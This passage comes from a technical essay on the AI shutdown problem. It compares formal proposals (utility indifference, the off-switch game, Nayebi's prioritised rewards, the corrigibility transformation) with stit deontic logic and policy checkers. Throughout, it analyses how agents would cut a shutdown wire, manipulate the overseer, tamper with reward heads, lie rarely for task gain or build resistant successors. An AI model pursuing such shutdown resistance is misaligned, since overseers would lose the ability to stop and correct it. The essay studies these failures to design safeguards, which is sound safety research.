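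Thornley proves three theorems that cover a wider class of agents. The first concerns the choice described earlier, whether to leave the button alone or manipulate it. Under six conditions, an agent that prefers to stay on will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers to be shut down will try to cause one. Among other things, the agent must think at least one step ahead, prefer better chances of the outcomes it prefers, and not mind the act of manipulating the button.

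This theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about shutdown, but the second theorem shows that useful agents will often have such a preference. For example, an agent that discovers facts and prefers more to fewer might have a short or a long life and discover between 0 and 5 facts in either, which gives 36 pairs of a short life and a long one. If it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short life and 3 in a long one, it must prefer 4 in a long life to 3 in a short one. It can therefore lack a preference in at most 6 pairs, one for each short life. In the other 30, it would prefer either that the button be pressed or that it be left alone. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive, complete (it can compare any two prospects) and unaffected by what other options are available.

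According to the third theorem, patience makes the problem worse. An agent that would give up 50 facts now to discover 101 at the next step would also give up the same 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering those 101. In the button case, lowering γ to 0.5 reduces the value of running forever to 2, so A would give up at most 2p to cut the wire. But an agent this impatient also cares little about any task that takes more than a few steps.

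Thornley's theorems show that an agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one of the conditions. They don't rule out a solution, so designers can look through the conditions for one that a useful agent could do without.

### Paying the agent for being shut down

Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, compensates the agent for shutdown. If P presses the button, A receives as much utility as it expected from carrying on. In the button case, keeping the wire is then worth 10(1 − p) + 10p = 10, the same as cutting it. Thornley notes that such an agent's preferences depend on which options it has.

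A now has no reason to cut the wire or to protect it. If maintaining the button lowers A's utility by 0.15, A does better by cutting the wire. If the wire is already broken, repairing it takes effort and gains A nothing. *Corrigibility Transformation* repeats two further objections from Soares and colleagues. The compensation depends on what A expects, so A can gain by convincing itself, just before P presses the button, that its future will be very good. The scheme also doesn't stop A from building successors that resist shutdown.

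### An agent unsure of what its principal wants

In the original off-switch game, A tries to maximise P's utility but is unsure what that utility is. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to P, and P knows which. Acting at once and switching off both have an expected value of 0. Waiting for P's decision has an expected value of 5, because P allows the action if it is good and stops A if it is bad. A therefore has an incentive to make sure P has a working switch.

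When A is confident, this incentive can be tiny. If A is 99.9% sure that the action is worth 10, acting at once is worth 9.98 and waiting is worth 9.99. If asking lowers the value of waiting by more than 0.01, A acts without asking. Nayebi cites a result by Andrew Garber and colleagues that giving the human more information, or the AI less, can weaken the AI's incentive to wait.

A more basic limitation is that A must already be trying to maximise P's utility. *Corrigibility Transformation* points out that giving an AI this aim is a difficult open problem. If developers got the aim wrong, A's deference could fail when they needed the button.

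### No preference between short and long lives

Thornley proposes giving up completeness. The agent would have preferences between lives of the same length but none between a short life and a long one. Lacking a preference differs from being indifferent. If A were indifferent between 3 facts in a short life and 3 in a long one, one extra fact in either life would make A prefer that life. If A instead lacks a preference between them, an extra fact need not create one, so A can lack a preference in all 36 pairs.

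A still needs a way to choose between actions that affect how long it will run. In a later version of the proposal, A decides as though it had no influence over how long it runs. *Corrigibility Transformation* objects that very unlikely events can then dominate the decision. Suppose one plan yields 5 facts in a short life and 10 in a long one, and each length is equally likely. Another yields 4 facts in a short life and 1,000 in a long one, but has only a one in a million chance of a long life. If A treats the two lengths as equally likely under either plan, it values the first plan at 7.5 facts and the second at 502. It therefore chooses the second and almost certainly discovers only 4 facts.

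### Five utilities in order of priority

Nayebi replaces the single reward with a weighted sum of five utilities, which he calls heads. The last column gives example weights that meet his conditions when the task head ranges from −10 to 10 and the smallest nonzero impact penalty is 0.5.

| Head | What it scores | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for proposing an action and waiting for P, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off | 73 |
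| Switch access | 0 if A leaves the chance of a working switch unchanged, down to −1 if not | 43 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if all of A's messages are true, −1 otherwise | 42 |
| Low impact | 0 if A leaves a range of other measures unchanged, down to −1 if not | 41 |
| Task | −10 to 10 | 1 |

If A acts without asking, it loses 2 × 73 = 146 on the first head. It could gain at most 84 + 41 + 20 = 145 from lying, having more impact and doing better at the task. It can't gain on the second head, because waiting leaves the switch working. An optimal A therefore always waits for P, though it then needs P's approval for every action.

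The switch-access head resembles the stit ban on disabling the button. It compares the chance of a working switch after A's choice with the chance if A had done nothing. Suppose a storm has a 20% chance of breaking the wire. If A keeps the wire, the chance of a working switch is 80% either way, so A scores 0. If A cuts it, that chance falls from 80% to 0 and A scores −0.8. Like the stit ban, the head doesn't penalise A for the storm. It also works when a wire cutter occasionally slips, a case the stit ban can't handle without probabilities. An earlier version of Nayebi's design compared the result with the present state of the world, so it would have penalised A for the storm.

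But the head penalises changes in either direction. If the wire is broken and nobody else will mend it, A scores −1 for repairing it, because the repair raises the chance of a working switch from 0 to 1. The design therefore discourages the repair that Soares and colleagues wanted to encourage.

Nayebi extends his guarantee to several rounds, with successors that inherit the same heads, but only if the discount factor γ is very low. Three safety margins must each exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the four safety weights and the maximum weighted task score. One of these margins is always smaller than the low-impact weight, and M is more than four times that weight, because the other three safety weights are larger. So 8γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1, which requires γ to be below 1/9 whatever the weights. An agent with so low a discount factor values a reward two steps away at about 1% of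 one now, whereas developers typically use a γ of at least 0.9. Thornley's third theorem suggests that such impatient agents would be of little use.

The guarantee also fails if an attacker overwrites the heads. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate his conditions. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, however.

### Letting the agent refuse for free

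The corrigibility transformation takes any goal that doesn't value its own preservation as an end and turns it into one that accepts updates. It treats shutdown as one kind of update. The construction has three steps:

1. Give A a free option to reject updates. Each action then comes in two versions, one that rejects updates and one that accepts them.
2. Estimate how well each action would serve the original goal if A rejected updates. Because rejection is free, paying to disable the button never helps.
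3. Reward A immediately with that estimate, whichever version it chooses, and add a small bonus δ for the version that accepts updates. Set the discount factor to 0, so that A cares only about this immediate reward.

Suppose completing a task is worth 10, disabling the button costs 1, and P will request shutdown if able to. With δ = 0.1, the four choices have these values:

| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
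|---|---|---|
| Leave the button, reject updates | 10 | 10 |
| Leave the button, accept updates | 0 | 10.1 |
| Disable the button, reject updates | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the button, accept updates | 9 | 9.1 |

The original goal favours ignoring the request, while the transformed goal favours leaving the button alone and accepting the request. A can still plan ahead, because the estimate in step 2 includes each action's long-term consequences. *Corrigibility Transformation* proves that A loses no performance before an update arrives, as long as A's goal doesn't affect how the world responds to A's actions.

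The paper tests the method in two small grid worlds. In the first, A can disable tiles that send shutdown commands, and should disable only the tiles that send improper commands. Agents trained with the transformed reward usually did this, while agents trained with the alternatives almost never did. In the second, A picks fruit and receives an update if it picks unripe fruit under supervision. The transformed reward came closest to the intended behaviour. A large bonus for receiving updates also worked fairly well, but agents trained with it often ignored ripe fruit next to them and went looking for an update.

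The transformation removes A's reason to resist updates, but A may still have other reasons to cut the wire. If maintaining the button reduces A's reward by 0.15, both the estimate in step 2 and the transformed reward are higher for cutting the wire. The paper's definition of corrigibility permits this, because A would cut the wire even if no update could change its goal. The stit ban forbids cutting the wire whatever A's reason.

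The free option to refuse also means that P can no longer guarantee shutdown by pressing, since A could reject the request. In stit terms, ◇[P cstit: F *off*] becomes false, and P has to rely on A's policy, as in the request case. Designers might accept this for an agent that could defeat its containment anyway, but it would be a poor choice for one that couldn't.

The paper acknowledges other limits. A might do permanent damage before an update arrives, or become so important to society that shutting it down would be worse than leaving it running. Extending the method to successors requires a way to identify which actions create them. The experiments did not include large language models.

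### Moving the wire

All these designs reward particular outcomes or actions, whereas the requirement to keep the principal able concerns what P *could* do. Skalse and Abate study such modal tasks by allowing the reward to depend on the environment's transition probabilities as well as on the state and action. One example is a penalty for entering any state from which P can't stop A. Their third theorem has two parts:

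- In any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies exactly as the modal reward does.
- Unless the modal reward is vacuous, no ordinary reward does so in every environment.

A modal reward is vacuous if a single ordinary reward gives the right ranking everywhere, so the second part follows immediately from the definition, as Skalse and Abate say. The first part holds because designers who know the environment can work out which states leave P unable to stop A and attach the penalty to those states. The substantive question is whether a given task is vacuous.

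A reward that works for the shutdown task in one environment can fail in another, as a variant of the button case shows. Suppose A must cut either a red wire or a green one, after which P may press the button. An MDP has only one agent, so P's behaviour becomes part of the environment, and "P can stop A" becomes "A has some chance of being switched off". If the red wire leads to the button, a penalty for cutting red works. If an electrician then swaps the wires, the same penalty makes A cut the wire P needs.

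A reward for going off would survive the swap, since A can go off only if the button works. But it fails when both cuts leave the button working and one of them makes P more likely to press, say by setting off a warning light. Consider four environments:

| Environment | Chance that A goes off after cutting red | After cutting green | Correct ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red leads to the button | 0 | 0.5 | green is better |
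| Green leads to the button | 0.5 | 0 | red is better |
| Neither does, and cutting green sets off the light | 0.1 | 0.9 | equal |
| Neither does, and cutting red sets off the light | 0.9 | 0.1 | equal |

Let *a* be the extra reward, before P acts, for cutting red rather than green. Let *b* be the extra discounted reward afterwards for being off rather than on. Cutting red is then better by *a* + *b*(r − g), where r and g are the chances of being off after cutting red and green, respectively.

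The first two rows require *a* − 0.5*b* < 0 and *a* + 0.5*b* > 0, so *b* must be positive. The last two require *a* − 0.8*b* = 0 and *a* + 0.8*b* = 0, so *b* must be 0. No ordinary reward can meet all four conditions. A reward that protects P's ability when the wire moves must favour shutdown, but then it also gives A a reason to cause a press.

The same stit formula for disabling the button gives the right result in all four environments. Someone must still know the wiring to build an accurate model in which to evaluate the formula, but if the wire moves, the designer has to correct only the model, not the requirement.

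Skalse and Abate sketch a way for an agent to learn some modal tasks. From each state, the agent would estimate how well it could achieve a secondary aim, such as returning to the start, and its main reward would depend on that estimate. For shutdown, the estimate would measure how easily A could get itself switched off, not whether P could switch it off. They exclude the task of always being able to receive a feedback signal, because that task makes sense only with more than one agent.

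### Strict priorities and a single reward

A single reward usually can't express strict priorities either. A lexicographic ranking compares policies on the most important reward and uses the next only to break exact ties. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward can reproduce this ranking if at least two of the rewards are nontrivial and neither equivalent nor opposite to each other. A single reward that preserved the first reward's strict preferences would have to rank policies exactly as the first reward does, so it couldn't break the ties.

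This matters for Nayebi's design because a weighted sum of rewards is itself a single reward. Suppose one policy never lies and scores 3 on the task, while another lies once in a thousand rounds and scores 4, and they are otherwise equal. A lexicographic ranking would put the honest policy first. Under the example weights, the lies subtract 0.001 × 2 × 42 = 0.084 and the better task score adds 1, so the sum puts the lying policy first. With larger weights, the sum would still put a lying policy first if its lies were rare enough.

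The result doesn't contradict Nayebi's single-round theorem, which concerns only the best policies. The best policy is still honest, because no gain on the task can compensate for a lie told with certainty. But training rarely finds the best policy, and the sum may then be higher for a policy that slightly violates a higher priority. With the example weights, Nayebi's bound on the effect of errors allows a policy that falls 0.1 short of the best total to fail in up to about 30% of rounds. Larger safety weights improve the bound only if the errors don't grow with them.

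Nayebi also proves that no single reward can satisfy his conditions in every environment where A can switch itself off, tamper with its reward or enter states that are catastrophic for people but rewarding for A. He says the gaps between the weights avoid this result. But a patient agent would gain from tampering if it could replace the whole weighted sum with a large enough constant. The design therefore also depends on keeping the heads out of A's reach, and Nayebi proposes to hard-wire them.

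### Seventeen ways to state an objective

Ordinary rewards are only one way to state an objective. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17, including linear temporal logic, several kinds of multi-objective reward, and reward machines, which change the reward according to what has happened so far. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The paper determines whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs.

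None of the practical formalisms can express everything that the others can. In an environment without chance, LTL can't put three deterministic policies in strict order, because each policy produces one history and a formula is either true or false of it. For instance, an LTL specification can't rank cutting the wire loudly below keeping it but above cutting it quietly. Stit formulas have the same limitation unless a designer adds values or combines several formulas.

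Discounted rewards have a different weakness, which is that a small enough change in a policy always changes its expected reward only slightly. For example, a policy that has a 0.1% chance of cutting the wire at each step while the wire is intact is certain to cut it eventually. It therefore satisfies G ¬*cut* with probability 0, while a policy that never cuts the wire satisfies it with probability 1. Yet if the reward is −1 for the cut and γ is 0.9, the expected penalty is only about 0.01. A larger penalty would increase the difference in expected reward, but that difference would still approach 0 as the chance of a cut approached 0.

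Probability thresholds are also hard to express. A designer might require successors to be obedient with a probability of at least 99% and not care about any improvement beyond that. Subramani and colleagues show that assigning a value to each history and maximising the average can't express this requirement, because it always favours a higher probability. The requirement can be expressed by applying a threshold to the average instead of maximising it.

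The most general formalisms in the comparison can rank policies in almost any way, but the paper conjectures that optimising them is intractable in general. Because the comparison lets designers rewrite an objective for each environment, an ordinary reward counts as able to express the task of keeping P able to stop A, even though no single reward works both before and after the wire is moved. The 17 formalisms include no stit logic, CTL or ATL, so the paper doesn't directly compare rewards with the languages that can express P's ability.

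### What rewards can do that formulas can't

Most of these impossibility results concern the ranking of all policies. Rewards are much less limited when designers only want one particular policy to be optimal. Skalse and Abate show that every stationary, deterministic policy is optimal under some reward. A policy is stationary if its action depends only on the current state, and deterministic if it doesn't randomise. The designer can give a reward of 0 for the prescribed action in each state and −1 for any other. In the button case, that means 0 for Keep and −1 for Cut. To train A to stop when asked, the designer must also include in the state whether P has asked.

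Such a reward restates the rule as numbers, which is the same circularity that arose when the ban on cutting had to follow from values. It also requires the designer to know the right action in every state. Skalse and Abate focus on rankings because training in a complex environment usually ends with an imperfect policy, so the reward has to rank imperfect policies too. A reward of −1 for every wrong action might penalise cutting the shutdown wire no more than a clumsy step.

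Unlike a stit formula without values or probabilities, a good reward can make such distinctions. It can penalise disconnecting the button for an hour more than for a second, or lowering the chance of a press by 40 points more than by 2. It can also limit how much effort A spends checking its own shutdown mechanism, which Soares and colleagues thought a sensible agent should do.

Designers can also learn a reward from examples. Subramani and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers trained a simulated robot to do backflips, using a reward model learned from people's judgements. Recognising a backflip is easier than defining one, and the same may be true of manipulation. Designers can learn formulas too, but Subramani and colleagues describe work on learning LTL objectives as preliminary.

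Thornley doubts that training A to dislike manipulating the button would be reliable, even with a well-chosen reward. After enough penalties for blocking the button, A might learn an aversion to manipulation in general or only to the methods it has tried. In the second case, it might still build a decoy button or get another agent to block the real one. The aversion might also be too weak to resist an unusually good opportunity to advance its goal. He thinks there is probably no simple formula for what counts as manipulating the button.

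The stit ban is such a formula for one part of manipulation, disabling the button. Designers could use it to label training examples, including examples of methods that nobody had thought to list, or to restrict the search for policies to those that obey it. These labels would make the training data more comprehensive, but they wouldn't ensure that A learned the general rule or that its aversion was strong enough.

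## Checking and training agents against stit obligations

Using a stit formula to label training examples, or to limit a search to policies that satisfy it, requires a program that checks whether the formula is true. Researchers have designed such programs for reasoning about duties in general, for analysing rules for self-driving cars, and for checking and training learning agents. The shutdown examples below are new applications of their methods.

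### Searching for proofs about duties

Lyon and van Berkel's algorithm decides whether a formula of their deontic stit logic is true in every model. It assumes that the formula is false on some history and derives what else must hold. For example, every agent must have an ideal history, and every combination of the agents' choices must contain at least one history. If every line of reasoning ends in a contradiction, the formula is valid and the steps form a proof. If a line instead reaches a stage where no rule adds anything new, the histories on that line form a finite counter-model.

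Without a safeguard, the search might never end. Lyon and van Berkel give a short formula about two agents with at most two choices each, for which every new history requires another. Their algorithm stops expanding a history if an earlier one on the same line has the same formulas attached to it. Negri and Pavlović's 2020 algorithm for ordinary stit lacks this check and can run forever on that formula.

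Lyon and van Berkel apply their algorithm to three tasks. The first is duty checking, which determines whether a duty follows from a list of duties and facts. For example, if A ought to keep the shutdown wire intact, and leaving a cabinet shut is enough to keep it intact, the algorithm can check whether it follows that A ought to leave the cabinet shut.

(⊗_A *intact* ∧ □(*shut* → *intact*)) → ⊗_A *shut*

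A duty to keep the wire intact doesn't entail a duty to keep the cabinet shut, because the counter-model contains an ideal history on which A opens the cabinet without touching the wire. But if the cabinet is so cramped that opening it always breaks the wire, then □(*intact* → *shut*) holds and the algorithm finds a proof of the entailment. The developers then know that the duty rules out all maintenance inside the cabinet.

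Compliance checking tests whether A's proposed choice conflicts with its duties. The algorithm searches for a proof that A ought to do the opposite. Say A wants to restart a server. The choice fails if the list of facts includes that restarting breaks the wire, because a duty not to restart then follows. If nobody has recorded that fact, the choice passes, so the check treats missing information as permission. In Lyon and van Berkel's example, driving to a friend's house complies with a promise to arrive by noon because no formula connects the car with the time of arrival.

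Joint-fulfilment checking tests whether the facts allow an agent to carry out all its duties. If A ought to stop at once and ought to hold up a girder, but can't do both, the algorithm proves a contradiction. Shea-Blymyer (2021), in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*, considers the closely related dominance logic flawed because it can't represent real dilemmas or duties that nobody can fulfil, although people can reason about both. In the logic, contradictory duties imply everything, including a duty to cut the wire.

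These checks can take a lot of computation. Lyon and van Berkel cite earlier results that satisfiability in stit without duties is NP-complete for one agent and NEXPTIME-complete for several, so with several agents, even verifying a proposed solution may take exponential time. Adding duties can't make the problem easier, because a formula that mentions no duties is satisfiable in the logic with duties exactly when it is satisfiable in the logic without them.

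The language also has no temporal operators, so it can't express the ban on removing P's power to stop A at the next moment. A developer can add a basic statement *disabled* and forbid A to see to it that *disabled* is true, but must then list every fact about what disables the button. Lyon and van Berkel leave temporal extensions and a working theorem prover to later research.

### Rules for self-driving cars

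Intel's Mobileye division proposed six rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, that are supposed to prevent all accidents if every car follows them. In a 2020 analysis, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas expressed four of these rules using the dominance ought. They considered the other two too vague to formalise, including one that requires cars to be careful where visibility is limited.

The first rule is not to hit anyone from behind. If it means that a car ought to see to it that no collision happens, it demands the impossible once a collision is unavoidable. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore changed it to

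⊙[A cstit: ¬[A dstit: *collision*]]

which has the same form as the duty not to disable the button. A car that can't avoid a collision satisfies it, just as A does if lightning is certain to destroy the wire.

The right-of-way rule caused more trouble. In the first version, each car ought to see to it that either it doesn't proceed or everybody else has given way. But a car sliding on a wet road can't help proceeding, so it ought to see to it that everybody else gives way. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas state this as a general theorem: if an agent ought to see to "φ or ψ" and φ has become impossible, it ought to see to ψ. Their final version adds a group duty to grant somebody the right of way, but the rule for each car still has an either-or form, so the theorem still applies.

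An oversight rule could have the same fault. Suppose A ought to see to it that it either pauses or has P's approval to continue. If a malfunction prevents A from pausing, A ought to see to it that P approves, which gives A a reason to manipulate P. A ban on deliberatively seeing to it that A continues without approval avoids this problem if P decides first. If P decides at the same moment as A, the ban forbids nothing, because P might still approve and A can't guarantee otherwise.

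Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also found a gap in the rules, which make a car responsible only for potential accidents between itself and another car. They argue that this lets a car facilitate accidents between others, for instance by braking repeatedly so that the car behind brakes and is hit by a third car. A shutdown rule that protected only A's own button would have a similar gap. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas formalise the permission as refraining from refraining, which is equivalent to doing, but this formula doesn't cover the braking example. Braking doesn't guarantee that the other two drivers will collide, so the car doesn't see to the accident. Similarly, an AI that talks P out of pressing doesn't see to it that P waits.

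Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also designed an algorithm for checking whether a system has a given duty. The user describes the system as an automaton, a diagram of states and transitions, and puts a number on each transition. The algorithm uses these numbers to calculate the value of a history. For each possible first action, it computes the best and worst values that could result. It discards any action whose best value is below another action's worst, then tests whether all the remaining actions guarantee the formula that states what the duty requires. The running time grows linearly with the size of the automaton and exponentially with the length of the formula.

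This test can give wrong results when values tie. With A's own values in the button case, Keep yields between 0 and 10 and Cut always yields 10. Keep's best value equals Cut's worst, so the test retains both actions, although Cut dominates Keep by Horty's definition. The program would therefore fail to report that these values give A a duty to cut the wire.

### Duties of a learning agent

Learning agents usually maximise expected reward. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) develops Expected Act Utilitarian logic for such agents and extends it to whole policies.

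A Markov decision process becomes a stit model by unrolling. The starting state becomes the first moment, and every later visit to a state becomes a new moment, even if the agent has been in that state before. The actions available in the state become choices at that moment. The value of a history is its discounted total reward. The expected value of a choice K is

Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′ | K) × max Q(K′)

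where the sum runs over the moments m′ that could come next, and the maximum over the choices K′ available there. The agent ought to see to whatever every choice with the highest Q guarantees. These choices correspond exactly to the optimal actions in the original decision process.

The formulas inside the duties come from probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which replaces "on all paths" and "on some path" with bounds on probability. For example, Prob≥0.9(F *off*) is true in a state if A has at least a 90% chance of going off eventually from there. Formulas can contain other formulas, so a requirement to obey requests with 99% reliability is

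Prob≥1(G(*asked* → Prob≥0.99(X *off*)))

Stit formulas without probabilities can't express such a threshold.

The request case shows why the 2024 paper added duties about policies. Suppose P asks A to stop with probability 0.2 if the wire is intact, and tries to ask with the same probability if A has cut it. A history is worth 10 if P waits, 5 if A stops on request, and −10 if P presses and A stays on. At m2, Stop is worth 5 and Continue −10. Keep is therefore worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 9, while Cut is worth 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 10 = 6. So A ought to keep the wire, but at m0 it has no duty to obey requests, because Keep also contains the history on which A ignores a request. The strategic ought assumes that A will act optimally from then on. The optimal policy is to keep the wire and stop when asked, so under the strategic ought A has a duty to obey.

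These duties depend entirely on the reward. If a history is worth 10 when A stays on and 0 otherwise, every optimal policy keeps A running, so A has a strategic duty to stay on.

### Checking a policy

To test a strategic duty, the checker in the 2024 paper does the following:

1. It finds an optimal policy by value iteration, which repeatedly revises an estimate of each state's value until the estimates settle.
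2. It deletes every transition that the policy doesn't use, so that only chance remains.
3. It runs Storm, an existing probabilistic model checker, to test the PCTL formula on what is left.

Strictly, a duty must hold under all optimal policies, but the checker breaks ties and examines only one. With the staying-on reward, an A that can ignore requests gets 10 whether it keeps the wire or cuts it. The checker would report a duty to keep the wire or a duty to cut it, depending on the tie-break, though A has neither. Utility indifference is designed to create such ties. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas note that the algorithm could be changed to require all optimal policies to satisfy the formula.

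They tested the checker's speed on a cart-pole system, in which an agent pushes a cart back and forth to balance a pole. The model had 50,000 states, 15 actions in each state and more than three million transitions. They wrote 20 formulas about the pole's angle and the cart's position, and reported times for seven of them. Checking whether the agent had each duty took 21 to 25 seconds on a 2.7 GHz processor. Checking whether *some* policy guaranteed each formula took 47 to 63 seconds. Duties were probably faster to check because following a single policy left fewer than 200,000 transitions.

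If the checker finds that a proposed reward gives A no duty to obey requests, the developers know that the reward is wrong before they train anything. But a positive result describes an optimal agent, and trained agents are rarely optimal. To learn about an agent they have trained, developers would skip the first step and run the other two on its policy.

### Training a policy to meet a duty

The 2024 paper also presents a way to change policies that violate a duty. Its main example is a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high winds. The drone moves in the direction it chooses 70% of the time and otherwise slips in another direction. It receives 10 points at the hospital and −1 everywhere else. The shortest route passes over a playground, which the drone ought to avoid with a probability of at least 0.75.

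The method calculates how small changes to the policy would affect the drone's expected utility and its chance of avoiding the playground. One version changes the policy in the average of the two directions of improvement. Another increases the chance of avoiding the playground when that chance is below 0.75 and increases expected utility otherwise.

| Policy | Expected utility | Chance of avoiding the playground |
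|---|---|---|
| Best for the reward alone | 142 | close to 0 |
| After averaging | slightly under 110 | close to 1 |
| After alternating | almost 120 | around 0.75 |

The alternating version keeps more utility because it gives up any safety above the threshold. That is acceptable if the threshold reflects the risk people are willing to take, but it makes the choice of threshold important. If developers required A to obey 95% of requests, the method would let obedience fall to 95% whenever disobeying increased utility.

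Under the logic's definition, the drone never had a duty to avoid the playground, because flying over it is part of the policy that maximizes the drone's reward. The designers imposed the duty from outside, and the method changed the policy to satisfy the formula inside the obligation.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also tried a conditional duty, under which the drone could fly over the playground if it visited a safety checkpoint. A policy that visited the checkpoint earned less than 40. It chose actions by location alone, so it couldn't switch to the shorter route after the visit.

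They also checked a contrary-to-duty obligation. With a high reward at the checkpoint, the drone ought to reach it at the next step with a probability of at least 0.7. If the wind blows it north instead, it ought to return to the start with a probability of at least 0.6 and try again. They forced the drone north and checked the second duty from there. Developers could test a duty to repair the button in the same way by starting the model with the wire broken.

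Another experiment used 24 randomly generated grid worlds containing coins worth 5 points each, which the agents were supposed to avoid with a probability above 0.75. While the agents explored, a program called a shield blocked forbidden actions. Agents that learned only from the reward never broke the rule during training, but without the shield their average chance of obeying it would have fallen below 0.2. Agents trained with the alternating method did much better, although their average chance of obeying levelled off below 0.75. Similarly, an AI that can't reach its shutdown wire in training might not learn to leave it alone, and could then cut the wire after deployment if somebody moved it within reach.

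The algorithm in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* instead starts with a policy that already meets the probability the duty requires. It then goes through the states one at a time, considers only actions that keep the probability high enough, and switches to the most valuable of these if that raises the expected utility. Makarova and Abbas prove that this process ends at a local optimum, a policy that satisfies the constraint and for which changing the action in any single state would either violate the constraint or fail to raise the expected utility. The process must end because each change increases the utility, so the algorithm never returns to an earlier policy, and there are only finitely many deterministic policies.

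A local optimum can be far from the best policy. In a six-state model where a robot had to reach a certain state with a probability of at least 0.3, the algorithm stopped at a utility of 26.03, while the best policy that met the constraint achieved 78.71. Makarova and Abbas therefore let the algorithm sometimes choose a permitted action at random. On a harder task, where the robot had to avoid a hazard until it reached a goal with a probability of at least 0.85, the algorithm succeeded most often when it chose at random 40% of the time, finding the best policy in 42 of 100 runs. These models are small enough that Makarova and Abbas could find the best policy by listing every policy.

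For shutdown, getting stuck at a local optimum is the better failure, because A still meets the constraint and loses only utility. But developers may blame the constraint for the poor performance and relax it.

### When the principal becomes part of the environment

These tools treat everyone except A as part of the environment, so P has no choices and ◇[P cstit: F *off*] has no useful counterpart. The ban on disabling the button is also difficult to express, because it requires both temporal formulas inside stit operators and stit operators inside temporal formulas. The grammar of Expected Act Utilitarian logic allows only the first.

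The nearest substitute is a minimum chance of shutdown, but that chance depends on how often P presses the button as well as on whether the button works. If P presses 1% of the time, Prob≥0.01(F *off*) is true when A keeps the wire and false when A cuts it. If P becomes more satisfied and presses only 0.5% of the time, A fails the test even if the button works perfectly. An A that misbehaves in order to be switched off passes easily.

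A better test uses two models. Developers would compute A's policy with a realistic P, then replace P with one who always presses, keep A's policy fixed and check Prob≥0.99(F *off*). A passes if and only if it keeps the wire, however rarely the real P would press. This resembles the intervention in Carey and Everitt's definition of obedience. However, it tests A only against the behaviour that the developers substitute for P's. If their substitute always presses at the first opportunity, they won't discover whether A ignores later requests.

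In practice, these tools make little use of stit. Makarova and Abbas say that their main theorem and its proof don't use the purely stit part of the logic, and the 2024 checker gives Storm an ordinary PCTL formula. The deontic operator determines which policy the checker examines. Neither program tests whether A, rather than P or the weather, disabled the button, although making that distinction was the main reason for using stit instead of a temporal logic.

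The methods also need a complete list of states, and an AI that reads and writes text would need far more of them than the cart-pole model had. The cart-pole model was itself an approximation built from recordings of a system acting at random, so a proof about the model applies to that system only to the extent that the approximation is accurate. Somebody must also label the states in which A counts as off, and if the label ignores running copies of A, the checker will report that A is shut down while copies are still running.

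Developers of language models currently state such requirements in prose. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. Developers can write prose rules without listing states, and can mention manipulation without defining it. But no program can prove that a model complies with such rules or produce a counter-model when two of them conflict. Similarly, Shea-Blymyer says that designers have no clear way to predict how changing the data will change the norms a system learns from it. Developers therefore have to test how a model behaves, as Schlatter and colleagues did in their shutdown experiment.
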